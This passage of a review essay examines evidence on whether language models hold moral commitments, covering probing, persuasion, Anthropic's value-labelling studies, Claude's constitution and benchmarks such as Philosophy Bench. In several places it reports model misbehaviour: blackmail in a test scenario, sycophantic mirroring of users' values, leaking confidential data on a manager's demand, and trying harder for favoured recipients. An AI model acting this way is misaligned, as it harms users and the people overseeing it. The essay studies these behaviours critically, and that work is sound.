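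The probes may have learned vocabulary. As a control, the researchers kept words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues" out of the instructions, but the models could still write those words themselves, and the probe read the hidden state immediately afterwards. It predicted labels that GPT-OSS-120B had assigned to the same text. A probe that detected words such as "obligation" or "harm" could predict those labels fairly well without detecting what had produced the verdict.

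Huang and colleagues report that steering could reduce drift by up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. To calculate this, they changed stored hidden states from 30 reasoning sequences and reran the probe on them. The models did not write any new reasoning, so the figures are an upper estimate of how much the probe's reading could change, not a measured improvement in consistency.

When the researchers steered the models during generation, they measured whether consistent reasoning went with more accurate verdicts. With steering, Qwen's accuracy advantage for consistent sequences over drifting ones rose from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, while Llama's fell from 1.3 points to −0.2. These changes are little evidence of anything beyond chance, because with about 200 consistent and 300 drifting sequences per model, each gap has a standard error of more than four points. The steered models also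 ran in a compressed form, while the unsteered ones didn't.

Drifting sequences were more susceptible to persuasion. The researchers challenged 20 consistent and 20 drifting sequences with an argument from consequences, an appeal to authority and an emotional appeal. Models reported a changed judgment in 88.3% of the challenges to drifting sequences and 68.3% of those to consistent ones, a ratio of 1.29 (p = 0.015).

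Most of the difference came from the argument from consequences, which changed 80% of the drifting sequences and 40% of the consistent ones. Without it, the rates would be 92.5% and 82.5%. The test also counted each sequence three times, which can make the p-value too small. Hard dilemmas might cause both the drift and the changed answers, and a model that changes its answer when given a new consequence may be responding sensibly. The result justifies a larger test with the same dilemmas in both groups, but it does not establish that switching frameworks makes a model easier to persuade.

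### From components to commitments

Researchers have run these internal tests only on models well below the current frontier, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues could study GPT-5 only through its text because its weights aren't public. The shared machinery that Liga and colleagues found was similar in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger ones. But Yu and colleagues found that moral directions were less stable in the larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest one, so not every result can be assumed to hold at larger sizes.

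These studies also leave unclear how the components relate to the explanations models give. Liga and colleagues measured the next word after short phrases, and Yu and colleagues measured ratings. Huang and colleagues did examine written reasons, but their steering experiment didn't test whether a particular reason had produced a particular verdict.

Researchers could run a more direct test using the case of the man who refuses an operation. They could give the model one version in which he understands the risk and another in which he is delirious, then copy the model's internal activity associated with his understanding from the first version into the second, without changing the prompt. If the model's verdict moved towards respecting his refusal, that activity would have influenced it. They could then repeat the test with a different patient and none of the same key words. If the activity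 had a similar effect in both cases, and the model cited the patient's understanding only when that activity was present, the explanation would be much harder to dismiss as a pattern of wording.

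## Values shown in real conversations and assigned tasks

Nearly all the experiments so far used prompts that researchers wrote or edited, and a model may have learned how people expect it to answer a dilemma. Ordinary conversations rarely look like tests. For example, a user might ask for help writing a message to a friend about the friend's novel. If the model praises honesty and then drafts empty compliments, the draft is better evidence than the praise of how much weight the model gives honesty.

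Researchers who study such a conversation can't rerun it with one fact changed, so they can't tell whether the friendship, the novel or the word "honest" shaped the reply. They also see only what people choose to ask. A user who wants blunt criticism may pick a different chatbot, and very few people ask for help with dilemmas like the trolley problem.

### Claude's conversations

The largest studies of this kind come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts.

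To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a short label to any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply. It could infer a value from the advice alone. For example, if a user complained that their work didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". For users, it recorded only values they stated explicitly. This produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users.

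The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Most of the common labels describe good service, so their frequency is weak evidence of moral commitments. How often other values appeared depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. A model might vary in this way because it responds to the relevant features of each case, or because it has learned to discuss relationships in the vocabulary of therapy.

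Human reviewers found that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is reassuring, although it is easier for reviewers to agree with a proposed label than to choose the same one independently. Huang, Durmus and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may tend to find helpfulness because its training emphasised being helpful. Since the company was studying its own product, labels from another developer's model would be a useful check.

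### Echoing the user or fitting the advice

Claude and the user shared at least one value label in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's stated values, 15.3% where it accepted the user's concern but suggested another way of seeing it, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted.

The method produces part of this contrast. Under the labelling prompt, a value counted as Claude's if Claude endorsed it in the user, and strong resistance meant promoting opposing values or refusing a request. Some matches also occur by chance, since "clarity" appeared in 16.6% of conversations whatever the user cared about. But only identical labels counted, so a user's "honesty" and Claude's "candor" would not match. The true rate of shared values could therefore be higher or lower than 20.1%.

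Even an exact rate wouldn't show whether Claude was fitting its advice to the person or repeating their words. Suppose two people ask whether to take a better-paid job in another city. One says that family comes first, and the other says that ambition does. Their values are relevant because they have to live with the decision, so a good adviser might tell the first to stay and the second to go. But a model could also tell both to take the job, describing it to the first as an investment in the family and to the second as a career step. The value labels in all four replies would match the person's, though only the good adviser used those values to decide what to recommend.

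Mirroring a user's values is harder to defend when it harms someone else. A user who asks whether to hide a colleague's fraud shouldn't get an answer more favourable to hiding it because they said that loyalty matters. Huang, Durmus and colleagues leave open how much of the mirroring is appropriate and how much is sycophancy.

Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the subjective conversations and mildly resisted them in another 2.4%. These percentages include conversations where the user expressed no clear values. Without those conversations, strong resistance made up about 4.7% of replies and support about 66%. Strong resistance usually came in response to requests that probably broke Anthropic's usage policy, such as requests for hacking techniques, and Claude stated ethical principles more openly in these replies.

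Huang, Durmus and colleagues suggest that resistance reveals a model's priorities more clearly. Claude's resistance shows that it doesn't adopt every value expressed to it, but a model that had only learned to recognise the vocabulary of forbidden requests would also refuse many of them. Borderline requests would be more informative, such as one that uses the same words a criminal would but comes from a company testing its own security.

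### Model versions and languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared 309,815 subjective conversations, drawn equally from three versions of Claude and 20 languages. The researchers merged the earlier labels into 339 broader values and had Claude mark which ones appeared in each conversation. They then looked for values that tended to appear together, and arranged them along four axes:

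- Deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouragement or accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: admitting uncertainty or producing a polished result.

After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If conversations follow a bell curve along the axis from deference to caution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A user might notice this difference over many conversations but could hardly use it to predict a single reply. The four axes together captured only 15% of the variation between conversations.

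Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as leaning most towards rigor doesn't quite fit the published figures. Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averages 0.10 towards rigor. With equal samples, the three models' averages should roughly cancel out, which would put Opus 4.7 at only about 0.07 towards rigor, less than Opus 4.6.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed people's ideas and joked with them. In English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic warns that two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may form different impressions of its quality. The value labels don't show whether the Hindi reply lists the same faults in a kinder tone, in which case a commitment to honesty could be intact, or leaves some of them out, which would mean that Claude gives honesty less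 weight in Hindi.

Statistical controls also cannot fully replace the fixed cases in the translation experiments, because the business plans that people submit in Hindi and Russian may differ in ways that broad categories miss. The labelling may also differ between languages. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic tested for this on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out a remaining bias. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, produced all the labels.

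### A written character

Some of the stability in Claude's replies is deliberate. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version focused more on explicit principles than on judging each situation. With the current version, Anthropic aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. The constitution is more specific about honesty, and a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* sets a substantially higher standard than many human views of ethics, which allow white lies such as claiming to love an unwanted gift.

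A document of this kind could teach a model either a set of phrases or a disposition that carries over to new cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence on this, describing attempts to correct misbehaviour such as blackmail in a test scenario. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve Claude's results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour on tests that did not resemble this material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough on their own.

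The first result would be expected if training had taught Claude to recognise a particular kind of prompt. The improvement from documents looks more like a commitment, because it extended to unfamiliar situations. However, the developer ran these tests itself, and they measured what Claude did, not whether its explanations gave the real causes of its behaviour.

A disposition learned from a text can still be a commitment, just as people can learn honesty from parents, teachers and professional codes. But a model trained on the constitution can repeat its language, so an explanation that sounds like the constitution is weak evidence that the principle it cites produced the verdict. Refusing to lie about an unwanted gift is also weak evidence, because the constitution discusses that example.

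### Instructions that change the answer

Philosophy Bench (2026), a test by Benedict Brady, gives models tasks in which doing what the user wants may break a moral rule. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes its 100 everyday scenarios. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classify each response by majority vote as more consequentialist or deontological.

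Recent Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would violate a duty, and tended to refuse a task rather than be dishonest. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. It carried out requests that others refused, and said little about the ethics. OpenAI's GPT-5 family made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%), but mostly avoided moral language and appealed to the user's preferences. Evidently, a model can make relatively few mistakes on such tasks without the lofty moral language common in answers to dilemmas.

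"Consequentialist" may be the wrong description of Grok. Handing over confidential data because a manager asked for it is obedience, whereas a consequentialist would first consider the harm to the customers. Researchers could tell the two apart with scenarios in which the user insists on a rule but breaking it would do more good. A consequentialist model would object to the rule instead of following it as an obedient one would.

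Brady also used the system prompt to push models towards duties or outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. Across the model families, prompts that favoured duties had a stronger effect than those that favoured outcomes. The Decoder doesn't report how large these shifts were, so it's unclear whether the other models barely changed or changed almost as much as Gemini.

A disposition that shifts in this way can still count as a moral commitment, depending on what the instruction adds. If a hospital tells a model that patients have agreed to hear test results only from their doctor, the model can withhold a result and still give honesty the same weight, because the instruction supplies a relevant fact. An instruction to think like a consequentialist adds no fact about the patients. If it leads the model to deceive them, the model gave weight to honesty only until someone asked for a different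 approach.

A model may still have commitments within an assigned role, just as a lawyer can argue any client's case but refuse to forge evidence. Suppose a model given a consequentialist prompt becomes willing to break minor office rules but still won't lie to a patient. Its respect for office rules was a default that the prompt could replace, while its honesty was much closer to a commitment. An average shift across 100 scenarios wouldn't show this difference.

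Gemini also refused more often after any kind of moral prompt, including one that favoured outcomes. Perhaps moral vocabulary alone makes it more cautious, which would be a lexical pattern. It could also have reasonably inferred that the prompt's writer cared about ethics. A system prompt that used the same moral words without recommending an approach would help distinguish these explanations.

Telling a model its own stated priorities doesn't reliably make its choices match them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of 16 values, and let them answer "depends" or "equal" instead. They then put each model's resulting ranking in its system prompt and had it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Adding the ranking often made the choices match it less well, and consistently did so for Claude models.

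The rankings depended on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to pick one of the two values every time, their rankings less accurately predicted the choices they made without the added prompt. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 with forced answers and about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose. Some of the apparent gap between stated values and choices therefore came from forcing models to state preferences they didn't clearly have.

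### Stated values and the work a model does

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) made a closer comparison, between the values a model selects to guide its advice and the values in the advice it then writes. For 4,941 requests for guidance, GPT-4o marked each of ten values, such as security or achievement, as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. An LLM judge then scored the values in GPT-4o's reply. Agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.30. It fell to 0.42 when the model reasoned in four steps before replying.

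Rakshit and colleagues see this as principled reasoning that fails to guide action. But their score weights rare labels as heavily as common ones, which makes the mismatch look larger. Their other measure, the average distance between stated and expressed values, implies that at least 6.6 of the ten labels matched exactly in a typical reply without reasoning. They also counted a mismatch when the model endorsed a value but had no occasion to mention it. Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models they tested and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. Since the models stated their values before they reasoned, some of the extra disagreement could come from thinking the case through.

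Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's stated preferences affect how well it performs tasks. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, including policies and saving lives in different countries. Their choices were orderly, and rankings fitted to them predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model wrote two versions for each task. Before one version, it was told that the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked high if its entry won, and before the other, an outcome it ranked low.

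Three LLM judges compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcome. The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do their best, the resulting version won 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that a model will act on them elsewhere.

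This is a good reason not to assume that a model's ranking of outcomes motivates its work, but it is weaker evidence about moral commitments, since a conscientious translator does equally good work whichever charity receives the fee. The less preferred outcome was also usually good, because three of the four sets of outcomes consisted entirely of saving lives. The models did worse when the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, and their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the drop may reflect that training more than how the models weighed the harm.

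Stated preferences did correlate with behaviour in a task where effort affected the outcome more directly. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models tried to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. They generally made more attempts for recipients they had rated as more likeable. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liking may not be the cause, because a model might give a suspicious-looking recipient a low rating and also see the error as a good reason to stop. But a user who read only that the transfer had failed could not know that the model tries harder for other recipients.
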